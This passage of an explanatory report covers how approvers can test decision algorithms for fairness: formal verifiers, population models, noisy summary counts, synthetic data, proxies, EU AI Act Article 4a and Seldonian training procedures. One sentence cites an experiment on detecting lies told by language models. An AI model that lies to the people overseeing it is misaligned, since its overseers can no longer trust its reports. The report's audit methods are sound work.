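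FairSquare's verdict follows with certainty from the population model, while VeriFair's can be wrong if its draws are extremely unrepresentative. Bastani and colleagues set the probability of this at no more than 1 in 10 billion, which is too small for an approver to worry about. They reran the 39 problems with a limit of 900 seconds. VeriFair solved each one within 200 seconds, while FairSquare ran out of time on four. Both tools gave the same verdicts on the other 35.

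They also tested a neural network that recognises drawings of dogs, using two other networks as population models. One generated sketches like those of people in the United States, and the other generated sketches like those from the rest of the world. The three networks had about 16 million parameters in total. The detector was supposed to recognise dogs in the foreign-style sketches at least 85% as often as in the American-style ones, but it recognised them only about 59% as often. VeriFair needed around ten minutes and 28,000 sketches to reach a result.

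A borderline case can take far longer. When Bastani and colleagues set the required ratio at 59%, almost exactly the true value, VeriFair had not produced a result after 96 hours. FairSquare has the same weakness, because it can't decide until its bounds exclude the threshold. An approver should set a time limit in advance and treat a timeout as a failure to prove fairness, so that a submitter can't present it as evidence that there is no problem.

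An error probability of 1 in 10 billion can give a false sense of security because it covers only errors from random sampling. If the lender used the first population model but real applicants resembled the second, VeriFair would almost certainly report, wrongly, that the rule was fair. Drawing more samples would make its estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

More recent methods still need information about the population. The 2026 survey describes a verifier by Boetius and colleagues (2025) that extends the exact approach to neural networks. It repeatedly splits the space of possible records into smaller parts and calculates upper and lower bounds on the selection rates, but it still needs a probability distribution over people. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) needs no population model, but it requires a sample of real records, which an outside approver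 may not have.

### Who could publish an official population model

The submitter should not supply the population model, since it could choose one under which its rule passes. Albarghouthi and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a government agency publish one, based for example on census data. Any organisation that uses an algorithm to make important decisions would have to measure the algorithm's fairness against this model. A national statistical office would be an obvious choice of publisher, and those of Senegal and Colombia already took part in the OPAL pilots.

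Testing the algorithm alone has several advantages. Every submitter would face the same test, the approver could run it before anyone accessed the data, and outsiders could repeat it. It would also take little work, which matters if the European health data access bodies turn out to be as overworked as Quinn fears.

The main objection is that a census describes everyone, while most algorithms judge a particular group. Albarghouthi and colleagues acknowledge that a program may be fair for one pool of mortgage applicants and unfair for another. People who apply for a loan already think they might get it, so the income gap between female and male applicants may be much smaller or larger than in the country as a whole.

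A census also lacks most of the columns that algorithms use. Some of Rotterdam's variables were caseworkers' opinions, such as how well a person copes with pressure, and no statistical office collects those. A census also doesn't record outcomes, such as whether a patient returned to hospital or a taxpayer made a mistake. An official model based only on a census could therefore support a test of demographic parity, but a test of error rates would need further data or guesses about the outcomes. If the agency filled the gaps by assuming that the missing columns were independent of everything else, unfair algorithms could pass, as unfair trees did in the FairSquare experiment under the simplest population model, which used the same assumption.

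Publishing the official model also creates problems. Submitters could adjust an algorithm until it passed on that model, even if it did no better on real people. The agency could keep a second model secret for the final check, but outsiders couldn't repeat that check. A detailed model might also reveal information about the people whose records went into it. The agency could protect them with differential privacy, but this usually makes a model less accurate for small minorities.

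An official model is worth having as a first screen for rules that use a few common characteristics, such as age, income and household size. It could reject bad rules early, but a pass should not count as approval. For hospital records, the data holder is much better placed to describe its own patients, and once it is involved, it may be simpler to let it run the test.

An approver can also test a rule under several plausible population models instead of looking for a single correct one. If the rule passes under all of them, the choice of model matters less. If the verdicts differ, the approver can work out which facts cause the difference and ask the data holder for only those. For the home loans, the approver would need only the total number of female and male applicants and how many in each group have incomes of at least 30,000 euros.

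## Testing on samples, synthetic data and summary counts

An approver who needs facts about real people has to get them from the data holder, but rarely needs the whole file. The data holder can share a random sample, records with most of the columns removed, or synthetic data that resembles the records. It can also run the test itself and send back only totals. These options suit a fixed rule, but with a training procedure, the approver can use them to test only the finished model.

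### A test that the data holder runs

As in the tax example, eight counts of right and wrong results are enough to compare two groups on the common fairness measures, so sending the individual records would add nothing to the test.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a finished readmission model from elsewhere, and an outside committee has to approve it. The test could work like this:

1. Before anyone sees a result, the committee writes down the version of the model, the groups, the fairness measure, the largest gap it will accept and the smallest group it will judge.
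2. The hospital selects records by a rule that the committee has set, such as every patient discharged last year. It adds each patient's group and whether the patient returned within a month.
3. It runs the model on its own machines, with every column that the model uses.
4. It counts the true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives in each group. It also reports how many patients it left out, and why.
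5. If the counts could expose someone, it adds noise under differential privacy.
6. The committee calculates the rates, the gap and the margin of error, and decides.

Amsterdam allowed a remote audit of its welfare model in a similar way. Zaccour and colleagues also mention that LinkedIn and Dailymotion gave totals with added noise to outsiders auditing their recommendation systems.

The committee cannot see steps 2 to 4, so it has to trust the hospital to do them properly. Tampering with very few records can change the verdict. Suppose a rule selects 240 of 800 people in the majority (30%) and 74 of 200 in a minority (37%). If someone deletes 20 of the selected minority members, just 2% of all the records, the rule selects 54 of the remaining 180, which is also 30%, and the gap disappears. Zaccour and colleagues warn that organisations may manipulate data before sharing it with auditors,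 and a data holder that has already paid for a rule has a motive to do so. An honest mistake can have the same effect, for example if a program drops everyone without a fixed address.

The committee can make cheating harder. It can compare the group totals with figures the hospital published earlier, which would reveal the missing 20 people. It can send a practice file with a known answer to check that the counting program works. It can also require the hospital to keep an unchanged copy of the test records, so that an inspector with access can repeat the test. The committee still can't check the result on its own, so it has to trust others. Encrypted computation and cryptographic proofs can replace some of that trust.

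### How large the groups have to be

Even honest counts can mislead when they cover few people. To see by how much, give each person a 1 if the rule selects them and a 0 if it doesn't. If the rule would select a share p of a large group, a randomly chosen member differs from the average by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p. The average squared difference, or variance, is:

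p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging over n people divides the variance by n. The gap is the difference between two such averages, and an error in either one affects it, so the variances add up. The standard error of the gap is the square root of their sum:

SE = √[pA(1 − pA)/nA + pB(1 − pB)/nB]

About 95% of the time, the measured gap will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. In the example with 800 and 200 people, the two terms are 0.3 × 0.7 / 800 = 0.00026 and 0.37 × 0.63 / 200 = 0.00117. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.00143, which is 3.8 percentage points, so the margin is 7.4 points. The measured gap was 7 points, so the true gap could be from about −0.4 to 14.4 points. The approver can't conclude from this test that the rule treats the groups differently, and has even less basis for concluding that it treats them alike.

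The minority accounts for more than four fifths of the variance. Adding people from the majority therefore hardly helps:

| People in the majority | People in the minority | Margin at rates of 30% and 37% |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 7.4 points |
| 1,600 | 200 | 7.1 points |
| 800 | 400 | 5.7 points |
| 500 | 500 | 5.8 points |

If an approver can have only 1,000 records, it should ask for 500 from each group instead of a simple random sample.

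If the approver accepts gaps of up to 5 points, a rule can pass only if the whole confidence interval for its gap lies within that limit. With selection rates of 30%, this requires about 650 people in each group, even if the measured gap is zero. A 1-point limit requires about 16,000 in each group. If the approver instead passed any rule whose gap was not statistically significant, submitters would have an incentive to test on as few people as possible.

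Error rates need even larger samples because each is measured on only part of a group. A false positive rate, for example, counts only people whose true outcome is negative. If they make up half of each group, the margin in the first row of the table rises from 7.4 to about 10.5 points. The formula is also unreliable for very small groups. If a rule selects none of 20 people, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a rule with a true selection rate of 14% would produce this result one time in 20. An approver that compares 20 pairs of groups at the 95% level should also expect about one false alarm.

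If the data holder counts everyone in its file, the gap in that file is exact and needs no margin of error. The approver still needs a margin to draw conclusions about next year's patients.

### What happens when the data is worse than a random sample

The formula assumes complete, accurate records. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits on two public American datasets to find out what happens when the records are worse. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and the other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They trained a model on 70% of each dataset and used the other 30% for the audit. The Georgia model predicted who would reoffend within three years, and the New York model predicted who had public health insurance.

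For the parole model, the researchers measured the gap in selection rates between Black and white people. For the insurance model, they compared white people with Black and Native American people and averaged the gaps in true and false positive rates. Both models had fairly small gaps, so the researchers created large ones by relabelling 95% of the people with a positive prediction as members of the disadvantaged group.

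The simulated auditor had one of three levels of access:

- counts of correct and incorrect predictions in each group
- individual records, together with the model's predictions or the chance to query it
- individual records without predictions, but with enough knowledge of the model's type and settings to train a copy

Auditors sometimes have to build a copy of an algorithm to test it. In 2023 the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net reconstructed the family allowance fund's fraud detection model and tested it on invented people.

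Zaccour and colleagues then degraded the data in five ways. They shrank the sample, removed columns, deleted values only from the disadvantaged group's records, added noise under differential privacy, or replaced the records with synthetic ones. They repeated this over 100 random splits of the data. Their main measure was the share of estimates that fell inside the 95% interval from the undamaged audit data. These are some of the results, the first for counts and the others for records with predictions:

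| Damage to the data | Parole, small gap | Parole, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at ε = 0.05, full audit data | 94% | 63% | 99% | 73% |
| 30% of the sample | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| 3% of the sample | 24% | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Six columns removed | 92% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| 5% of key values missing in one group | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
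| Synthetic data (CTGAN) | 3% | under 1% | 6% | under 1% |

An estimate outside the interval can still lead to the right conclusion, for example if the gap is 60 points and the estimate is 50. The danger is an estimate that misses or reverses a gap. The parole model disadvantaged Black people by 7 points, but in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and in 25% of samples of 500, it appeared to disadvantage white people instead.

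The standard error formula predicts far fewer reversals, about 1% and 4% for two groups of equal size. The simulation retrained the model for each split and resampled the audit data, which adds variation that a single fixed rule doesn't have, so the published figures are probably too pessimistic for an approver testing one rule. But even by the formula, a sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 8 points, which is too wide to detect a 7-point gap.

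Missing columns distort an audit only if the auditor has to run the model on the reduced file. Removing five to seven of the least important columns made the parole audit unreliable, and removing only two or three did the same to the insurance audit. Where the true gap was large, the missing columns made it look smaller. An auditor who doesn't know which columns the model uses can't notice this. The data holder can avoid the problem by running the model before removing the columns.

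Missing values in one group's records are harder to repair. When 1% of the values in the five most important columns were missing from the disadvantaged group's records, only 72% of estimates on average fell inside the interval. For an auditor with a copied model, the figure was 25%. Missing values exaggerated small gaps between groups and hid part of large ones. The hospital in the example should therefore report how many patients it left out of each group.

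Copied models otherwise gave reliable results, but the auditor needs extra records to train them. For the parole data, Zaccour and colleagues estimate that the sample would have to grow by about 160%. An approver can usually avoid needing these extra records, because a submitter that wants approval has good reason to provide the model. Zaccour and colleagues also audited models trained with differential privacy, which needed larger samples and complete columns.

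### How much noise the counts can bear

Noisy counts did best. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that these counts give reliable results at ε = 0.05 with more than 5,000 people, and that ε must be about 0.5 with 1,000 people. Even an ε of 0.5, the weaker privacy setting, gives individuals strong protection.

Their detailed results give less support to the first claim. With 5,000 people and ε = 0.05, only 45% of estimates for the large parole gap and 10% for the large insurance gap fell inside the interval. At ε = 0.5, the figures were 97% and 44%. The insurance figure stays low partly because 5,000 people are a small fraction of that audit dataset. The results for small gaps are identical for 1,000 and 5,000 people, which looks like a copying error.

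A calculation helps to settle what an approver should ask for. Each person is included in only one of the eight counts, so adding noise with a scale of 1/ε to every count protects the whole table at ε. If the rule selects about 30% of a group of n people, the noise gives that group's rate a standard error of roughly:

1.5 / (ε × n)

At ε = 0.05, with two groups of 2,500 people, the error is 1.2 points in each group's rate and 1.7 points in the gap between them. That is small enough to detect a gap of 7 points but not one of 2. With two groups of 500, the error in the gap is 8.6 points, which makes the test useless. The size of the smaller group matters most, so a dataset of 5,000 people with a minority of 200 would have an error of about 15 points in the minority's rate.

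At ε = 0.5, the noise is ten times smaller. In the example with 800 and 200 people, it would widen the margin only from 7.4 to 8.0 points. An approver should therefore ask for an ε of about 0.5 unless all the groups are large.

Zaccour and colleagues want organisations to publish noisy counts by default, but not as a replacement for access to individual records, because totals can't show why a gap exists. An investigator who has to explain or correct a gap needs to know its cause. An approver can decide whether a rule meets a limit set in advance without knowing the cause, and if the rule fails, the submitter can look for it.

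### Why synthetic records hide gaps

An approver can examine synthetic records as often as it likes. A generator learns patterns from the real records and creates artificial people with similar patterns. But a fairness gap depends on how group membership relates to the rule's other inputs, and generators often weaken such relationships, so a test on synthetic records may mismeasure the gap.

The home loan rule approved women 59% as often as men when men earned more, and equally often when average incomes were the same. If a generator reproduces the overall range of incomes but loses most of the connection between income and sex, the rule will look fair on the synthetic applicants even if it is unfair to the real ones.

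Zaccour and colleagues tested four generators of synthetic data and found that whenever the real data had a gap in treatment, the synthetic data understated it. PrivBayes, which is designed to satisfy differential privacy, produced data that suggested equal treatment every time, even when the real gap was large. The other three (Gaussian Copula, CTGAN and CopulaGAN) reproduced part of the difference between small and large gaps. The researchers conclude that synthetic data should not replace real data in fairness tests.

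The failure of four generators doesn't prove that every future one will fail. An approver could reasonably trust a synthetic file if the data holder had shown that the rule's gap was the same in the file and in the real records. But the data holder would have to measure the gap in the real records to show this, and could then report that measurement instead.

Private synthetic data can also mislead people about other questions. In *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation*, Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026) gave four researchers synthetic records of when schoolchildren studied with an e-book and how well they did in mathematics. The synthetic data imitated three year groups of 120 pupils each, at ε = 1. The researchers looked for patterns in it, then submitted 25 requests to run their code on the real records.

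For each request, the researchers rated how far the real data confirmed their findings. They reported that it confirmed none of the findings for 8 requests, some for 16 and most for 1. If these ratings count as 0, 0.5 and 1, the average is 0.36. In their later paper on ReLEAF, Ito and colleagues describe this as 36% of analyses replicating, but it is an average of the researchers' own ratings.

The test was also hard. There were few pupils, each with 68 measurements of study time. Language models wrote the programs that generated the synthetic data, and the only statistics they received from the real records were noisy figures on how often pupils did no studying at certain times of day. Results might be better with a larger dataset and richer statistics.

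Still, the study shows the risk of relying on a general quality score. Synthetic data can resemble the real records overall and still give the wrong answer to the question that matters. By a standard measure of statistical similarity, the synthetic data was about equally good for all three year groups, but the average rating ranged from 27% to 50%.

Ito and colleagues recommend using synthetic data to explore and the real records to confirm, as ReLEAF does. An approver can use synthetic records to check that a test program runs and handles missing values before the data holder runs it on real ones. Running it on real records still puts privacy at risk. In simulated attacks, the exact results of one researcher's analyses contained few numbers but revealed much more than the other researchers' results about whether a particular pupil was in the data. That researcher had used a method for finding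 causes that is sensitive to unusual individuals. A data holder should therefore check what a test calculates as well as how many numbers it returns.

### More queries or a deeper look inside the model

Submitters often resist showing how a model works, and an approver has to decide whether to insist. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much deeper access helps an audit. They trained 1,650 small neural networks whose average predictions for two groups differed by known amounts. Then they trained another network, the auditor, to estimate that difference in models it had not been trained on.

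The auditor received a model's answers to between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group. At the lowest level of access, it received only the predictions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each prediction and then the values inside the model's three hidden layers. The researchers also varied the auditor's size, from 500 to 200,000 parameters.

For auditors with at least 10,000 adjustable parameters, increasing the number of queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. Deeper access helped less because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information. Deeper access mattered more in the study's other two experiments, which were on detecting falsified answers from a model's owner and detecting lies by language models.

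These were tiny models with five inputs, and the data was artificial. Goyal and colleagues drew the queries from the same population in which they measured the true gap, so the test did not cover a mismatch between the two. The auditor could also learn from more than 1,000 similar models with known gaps. An approver without such a collection has to compare the groups' selection rates directly. With 100 queries and selection rates near 30%, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points.

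The main finding is still convincing because it agrees with the standard error formula, which includes the number of people but nothing about the model's internals. An approver that wants to measure a fairness gap should negotiate for more people in the sample before negotiating for access to the model's internals. If it suspects that the submitter is falsifying the answers, it should insist that the data holder run the model.

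### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

None of these tests works if the data holder doesn't know who belongs to which group. A hospital usually records sex and age but may not record ethnicity or religion. An approver might then use a proxy, such as a person's name or district. Zaccour and colleagues cite research by Kallus and co-authors that found proxies unreliable for measuring disparities.

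A small example shows how badly they can mislead. Suppose a city knows from its census how many members of a minority live in each area, but not who they are. It uses a rule to select people for welfare investigations:

| | Minority residents | Majority residents | Share of all residents selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern district | 600 | 400 | 50% |
| Rest of the city | 400 | 3,600 | 20% |

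An approver that counts everyone in the northern district as minority and everyone else as majority would report a gap of 30 percentage points. If the rule selects minority and majority residents of each area at the same rate, it selects 380 of the 1,000 minority residents (38%) and 920 of the 4,000 majority residents (23%), so the true gap is 15 points.

But the table does not show that the rule treats neighbours alike. If the rule selects majority residents first in both areas, it selects only 100 minority residents. The minority's rate is then 10% and the majority's 30%, so the minority is better off by 20 points. If it selects minority residents first, the minority's rate is 90% and the majority's 10%, so the minority is worse off by 80 points. Each area's totals are the same in all of these cases.

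A more accurate proxy narrows the range, but a method that reliably inferred each person's ethnicity from their name and address would itself create sensitive information about everyone in the file.

It is better to ask people their ethnicity, or to find an organisation that already has this information. The data holder could ask a random sample to answer voluntarily, although those who refuse may differ from those who answer. Or a statistical office with ethnicity records could combine them with the rule's results and publish only the counts. Zaccour and colleagues mention a similar idea, in which a regulator or a charity looks after the data for an audit.

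### What Article 4a allows

European data protection law restricts the use of particularly sensitive information, which it calls special categories of personal data. According to the glossary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health, genetic data and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, but a hospital test that compares women and men still uses health data, because it requires records of who was readmitted.

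The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act. The article allows providers of high-risk AI systems to "exceptionally" process special categories of data as far as this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but the Council and the Parliament raised the standard, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

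The AI Act had already allowed providers of high-risk systems to do this. Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. These added groups may use the permission only if the bias is likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The regulation's preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences.

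Anyone who relies on the exception must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough to detect and correct the bias.
- Technical limits restrict further use of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including replacing names with codes.
- The organisation controls and documents access, and admits only authorised people who have a duty of confidentiality.
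- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The first condition makes the evidence on synthetic data legally useful. A data holder can cite the simulations by Zaccour and colleagues to explain why it needs real records, but it should also explain why their results apply to its own data.

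The fourth condition prevents a hospital that relies on this exception from sending patients' ethnicity to an outside approver, even in a small sample, but the hospital can still run the test itself. The article doesn't mention summary counts, but counts for large groups do not identify anyone, so the hospital could probably send those.

Article 4a fits some data holders better than others. A hospital that will use the readmission model is a deployer. A statistical office that only holds the ethnicity data, or a hospital that only lends its records to test someone else's model, is neither a provider nor a deployer and would probably need another legal basis. A submitter may count as a provider, but it doesn't have the records, and a data holder that relies on Article 4a can't pass them to the submitter.

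The permission already applies, so that providers of high-risk systems can look for bias before their main duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028. The article states that it creates no obligation for anyone else to look for bias, so an approver that wants them to test for it has to make the test a condition of approval.

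## Training procedures that test their own result

An approver reviewing a training procedure has no finished model to test, but can require the procedure to test any model it produces and withhold those that fail. The approver then knows before the run how likely the procedure is to release an unfair model.

### A limit on the chance of an unfair model

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call such procedures Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Someone chooses a fairness measure, the largest gap to allow, and a number δ, the largest acceptable probability of returning a model that exceeds this gap. (It has nothing to do with the δ of differential privacy.) The guarantee is:

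Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the training procedure, and a(D) is the resulting model. The function g is the model's gap in the whole population minus the permitted gap, so it is positive if the model is unfair. The probability is over random samples of patients, because a different sample would have led to a different model. The procedure may return "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and this always counts as fair. The inequality has to hold whatever population the data comes from, so an approver can verify it without knowing anything about the patients.

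δ is the maximum share of all runs on fresh data that return an unfair model, and the total includes runs that return no model. Suppose δ is 0.05 and 1,000 hospitals run the procedure, but 900 of them get no model. About 50 of the 100 models returned, or half, could be unfair without breaking the guarantee. An approver should therefore ask how often a procedure returns no model, as well as what its δ is.

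Each fairness limit also has its own δ. With three limits at 0.05 each, the chance that a model breaks at least one of them could be as high as 15%, so an approver who wants 5% overall has to divide that 5% among the limits. In one version, the user enters the limit as a formula. The University of Massachusetts' page *AI Safety* gives the example |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, which keeps the false negative rates of men and women within 10 percentage points of each other. An approver could write the formula itself rather than let the submitter choose it.

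### How the procedure works

A simple Seldonian procedure has four steps:

1. The program splits the records into two parts. The first algorithm that Thomas and colleagues describe uses 20% of the records to choose a model and holds back 80% for the test.
2. Using only the 20%, it looks for the most accurate model that it predicts will pass the test. This model is the candidate.
3. It runs the candidate on the held-out records and calculates an upper bound on the fairness gap. The method of calculation ensures that the true gap exceeds this bound with a probability of at most δ.
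4. If the bound is within the permitted gap, the program returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The guarantee comes entirely from the last two steps, so it holds for any candidate, as long as the choice of candidate did not depend on the held-out records. A better search in step 2 does not strengthen the guarantee, but it produces more accurate models that pass more often.

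This makes the approver's job much easier, because training code can be long and obscure but the test is a few lines. The data holder could also set the test records aside and run its own test program, so that the submitter's code never touches those records. The approver would then not have to check the training code for fairness, only for privacy.

Developers often test a model and then retrain it on all the records, including the held-out ones, to make it more accurate. Doing so here would void the guarantee, because the retrained model is a new one that nobody has tested. Submitters may be tempted to retrain because the candidate has learned from only a fifth of the data. A submitter who wants more training data should instead assign more of the records to training before the test, which keeps the guarantee but makes the test less precise.

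### An example with 1,000 and 5,000 people per group

Suppose the approver allows the shares of women and men whom the readmission model flags to differ by up to 0.10 (10 percentage points), and sets δ at 0.05. On the held-out records, the candidate's gap is 0.04.

The program pairs each woman with a man and subtracts his result from hers, counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0. Each difference is 1, 0 or −1, and their average is the observed gap. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper bound on the true gap, where m is the number of pairs:

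upper bound = observed gap + 2 × √[ln(2/δ) / (2m)]

The factor 2 before the root is the distance from −1 to 1. The logarithm contains a 2 because the gap could favour either sex, so each direction gets half of δ. With δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.69.

| People per group | Margin | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.126 | No Solution Found |
| 2,050 | 0.060 | 0.100 | Model returned, just |
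| 5,000 | 0.038 | 0.078 | Model returned |

The refusal at 1,000 pairs does not show that the model is unfair. If the true gap is 0.04 and the model flags about 30% of each group, it will pass a test with 1,000 pairs only about 10% of the time, and a test with 5,000 pairs about 99% of the time.

Hoeffding's inequality gives such a wide margin because it assumes nothing about how the differences are distributed within their range. Student's t-test gives a much narrower one by assuming that the average difference is roughly normally distributed. With 1,000 pairs and about 30% flagged, the upper bound would be 0.08 and the procedure would return the model. Thomas and colleagues call this version "quasi-Seldonian" because its guarantee is only approximate. The assumption is mild for a yes-or-no result with 1,000 people per group, and most approvers could accept it. It is riskier for small groups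 and rare outcomes.

### Why this is possible when no useful rule is fair everywhere

Every useful fixed rule has a large fairness gap in some imaginable population, yet a Seldonian procedure comes with a guarantee for all populations. The two statements are about different things:

- **Fixed rule:** the same rule must have a small gap in every population.
- **Procedure:** in every population, the procedure must rarely return a model that has a large gap in that population.

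The procedure tests the model on held-out records sampled from the population and returns it only if it passes. In an extreme population where the model flagged every woman and no man, the test would detect the gap, and the procedure would not return the model.

The model that the procedure returns is a fixed rule like any other, so a hospital in another city that copies it would have to run the procedure, or at least the test, on its own records. The test does not depend on how a model was trained, so a data holder can also apply it to a finished model and refuse to use that model if the bound is too high, with the same limit on the chance of a wrong pass.

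### The original experiments

Thomas and colleagues began with invented job applicants, who also appear in an earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017). The applicants belonged to two groups of equal size, and the task was to predict their aptitude from the quality of their résumés. Ordinary linear regression underrated the stronger group relative to the weaker one by 0.67 on a scale from about −3 to 3, although it was not given the applicants' group membership. More data would not have helped, because a résumé is a noisy sign of aptitude. The most accurate predictions therefore lie closer to the overall average than people's true aptitudes do, which underrates the stronger group.

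The researchers then permitted a difference of 0.1 and set δ at 0.05. The version with Hoeffding's inequality never exceeded the limit in 200 trials at each data size, but it needed about 300,000 applicants to return a model in more than half of the trials. The t-test version needed about 10,000. Hoeffding's margin grows with the largest possible error, and errors in predicting a score can be far larger than the differences of 1, 0 or −1 in the readmission example.

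The researchers also used real data from 43,303 Brazilian students to predict grades in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods underrated women relative to men by 0.27 or 0.28 grade points on a four-point scale. Three variants of the quasi-Seldonian procedure, with a limit of 0.05 on this difference, reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.03 but were slightly less accurate. Adding a penalty for unfairness to ordinary training also worked if the penalty was large enough, but a user would not know the right size in advance. With a penalty a tenth as large, the difference was still 0.26.

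The researchers repeated this test 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time, and the procedure always returned a model. The runs shared nearly all their data, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. A further experiment was more convincing. Its models predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five fairness measures, with 250 random samples drawn at each data size. The Seldonian procedures returned unfair models less than 5% of the time in every case. Two other methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated some of the limits, and with little data they did so even on measures they were built for.

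The experiment's limits were generous, however, allowing a gap of 0.15 for demographic parity and a tolerance of 0.35 for equalised odds. An approver who wanted a margin a third as wide would need data on about nine times as many people.

The last experiment concerned physical harm. In a simulation of people with type 1 diabetes, a quasi-Seldonian procedure adjusted insulin doses on condition that low blood sugar did not become more common. It never broke this condition in 200 trials, and found improvements with one to five months of data. A standard method often made low blood sugar more common, even though it was penalised for doing so. An approver could use the same approach for other harms, but Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not prevent behaviour the user never considered.

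### Small groups and frequent refusals

The number of pairs cannot exceed the size of the smaller group. If the held-out records include only 200 members of a minority, the margin in the readmission example is 0.19, and the procedure rejects the model even when the observed gap is zero. Calculating a separate margin for each group uses the extra majority records, but with 10,000 of them the total margin is still 0.12.

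The procedure needs about 2,050 minority patients in the test to return a model with an observed gap of 0.04. If the minority makes up 10% of all patients and the test uses 80% of the records, the hospital needs records from about 25,600 patients. Several hospitals could pool their records to reach that number, but the guarantee would then apply only to their combined patients, and the model could still be unfair at one of the hospitals.

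It is better to allow a training procedure to return no model than to require one every time. A procedure that always had to return a model could meet a limit on demographic parity by flagging nobody whenever data was scarce, which would help no one. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves a related limitation for any procedure that always returns a yes-or-no model from a fixed amount of data. For every such procedure, there is a population where a perfect model exists but the procedure's models misjudge, on average, at least a quarter of the people outside one group.

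Refusal also has drawbacks. Thomas and colleagues point out that it works best when there is an existing way to make the decision. Without a model, a hospital would have its doctors choose which patients get extra care, and their decisions may have a larger fairness gap that nobody has measured. The approver should ask the hospital to measure that gap if it has records of those decisions. Frequent refusals also tempt everyone involved to leave the smallest group out of the test, although its members may need the test most.

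### Running the procedure until it passes

A submitter who gets "No Solution Found" will want to change something and try again. If each of 20 independent runs has a 5% chance of returning an unfair model, the chance that at least one does is 64%. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this kind of search within a single fairness measure to p-hacking, in which researchers repeat an analysis until the result looks significant.

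The simplest rule is to allow one attempt. The procedure in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) follows this rule and does not look for another candidate after a failed test. An approver can allow more attempts if it sets the number in advance and divides δ by that number. Thomas and colleagues did this in the diabetes simulation, where they tested several candidates on the same data.

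With the correction for repeated attempts, the number of pairs required grows much more slowly than the number of attempts. For the readmission model with an observed gap of 0.04, one attempt requires about 2,050 pairs, 20 attempts at δ = 0.0025 each require about 3,700, and 100 attempts require about 4,600.

When the procedure refuses a model, the data holder should report the refusal without any figures. A submitter that sees the measured gap each time can gradually tune its models to the held-out records, and dividing δ is then no longer enough. Dividing δ is enough if the submitter learns only that the procedure refused, because it can't use that to adapt the next candidate to those records. Withholding the figures is frustrating for an honest submitter, who won't know whether the model was unfair or the hospital had too few records.

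Developers of AI agents that modify themselves face the same statistical problem, because they must repeatedly decide whether a change is an improvement. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) fixes each candidate before collecting a fresh sample to test it, and splits the permitted error among the candidates. A busy hospital could use each year's new patients as its fresh sample. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) reuses one test set but fixes in advance how to divide the permitted error. In a trial of 11 ways of dividing it, none of the 317 changes that passed was a mistake.

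Retrying is harmless if it happens before the final test. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a model up to 100 times, picked the version with the smallest disparity on one set of records and then measured that version on another set. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) adds a way to decide when to stop, by calculating an upper bound on how much further retraining could help. On its datasets, choosing the least discriminatory model reduced accuracy only slightly. A Seldonian procedure can do all of this in step 2.

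These rules work only if someone counts the attempts. A submitter could rename a rejected procedure and send it in again, or send it to 20 hospitals and publish only the model that passed. OPAL's log of requests would reveal repeat submissions to a single repository, but approvers would have to share their logs to detect submissions to several hospitals.

### What the records have to be like

The calculation treats the held-out records as independent draws from the population the model will serve, but hospital records often aren't independent. If the file has one row for each admission, and each patient has five nearly identical admissions, 5,000 rows per group contain little more information than 1,000 patients. The program would report an upper bound of 0.08 when it should be about 0.13, and would return a model it should withhold. The same patient could also appear in both parts of the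 split. The reviewer should check that the program splits and counts by patient.

The guarantee also covers next year's patients only if they come from the same population as those in the file.

Wrong group labels can hide a gap between groups. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and a quarter of each are recorded as the other sex. A true gap of 0.12 then looks like 0.06. With 5,000 pairs, the upper bound is just under 0.10, so the procedure returns the model even though it is unfair. An error rate that high is unlikely for sex but quite possible for ethnicity inferred from names.

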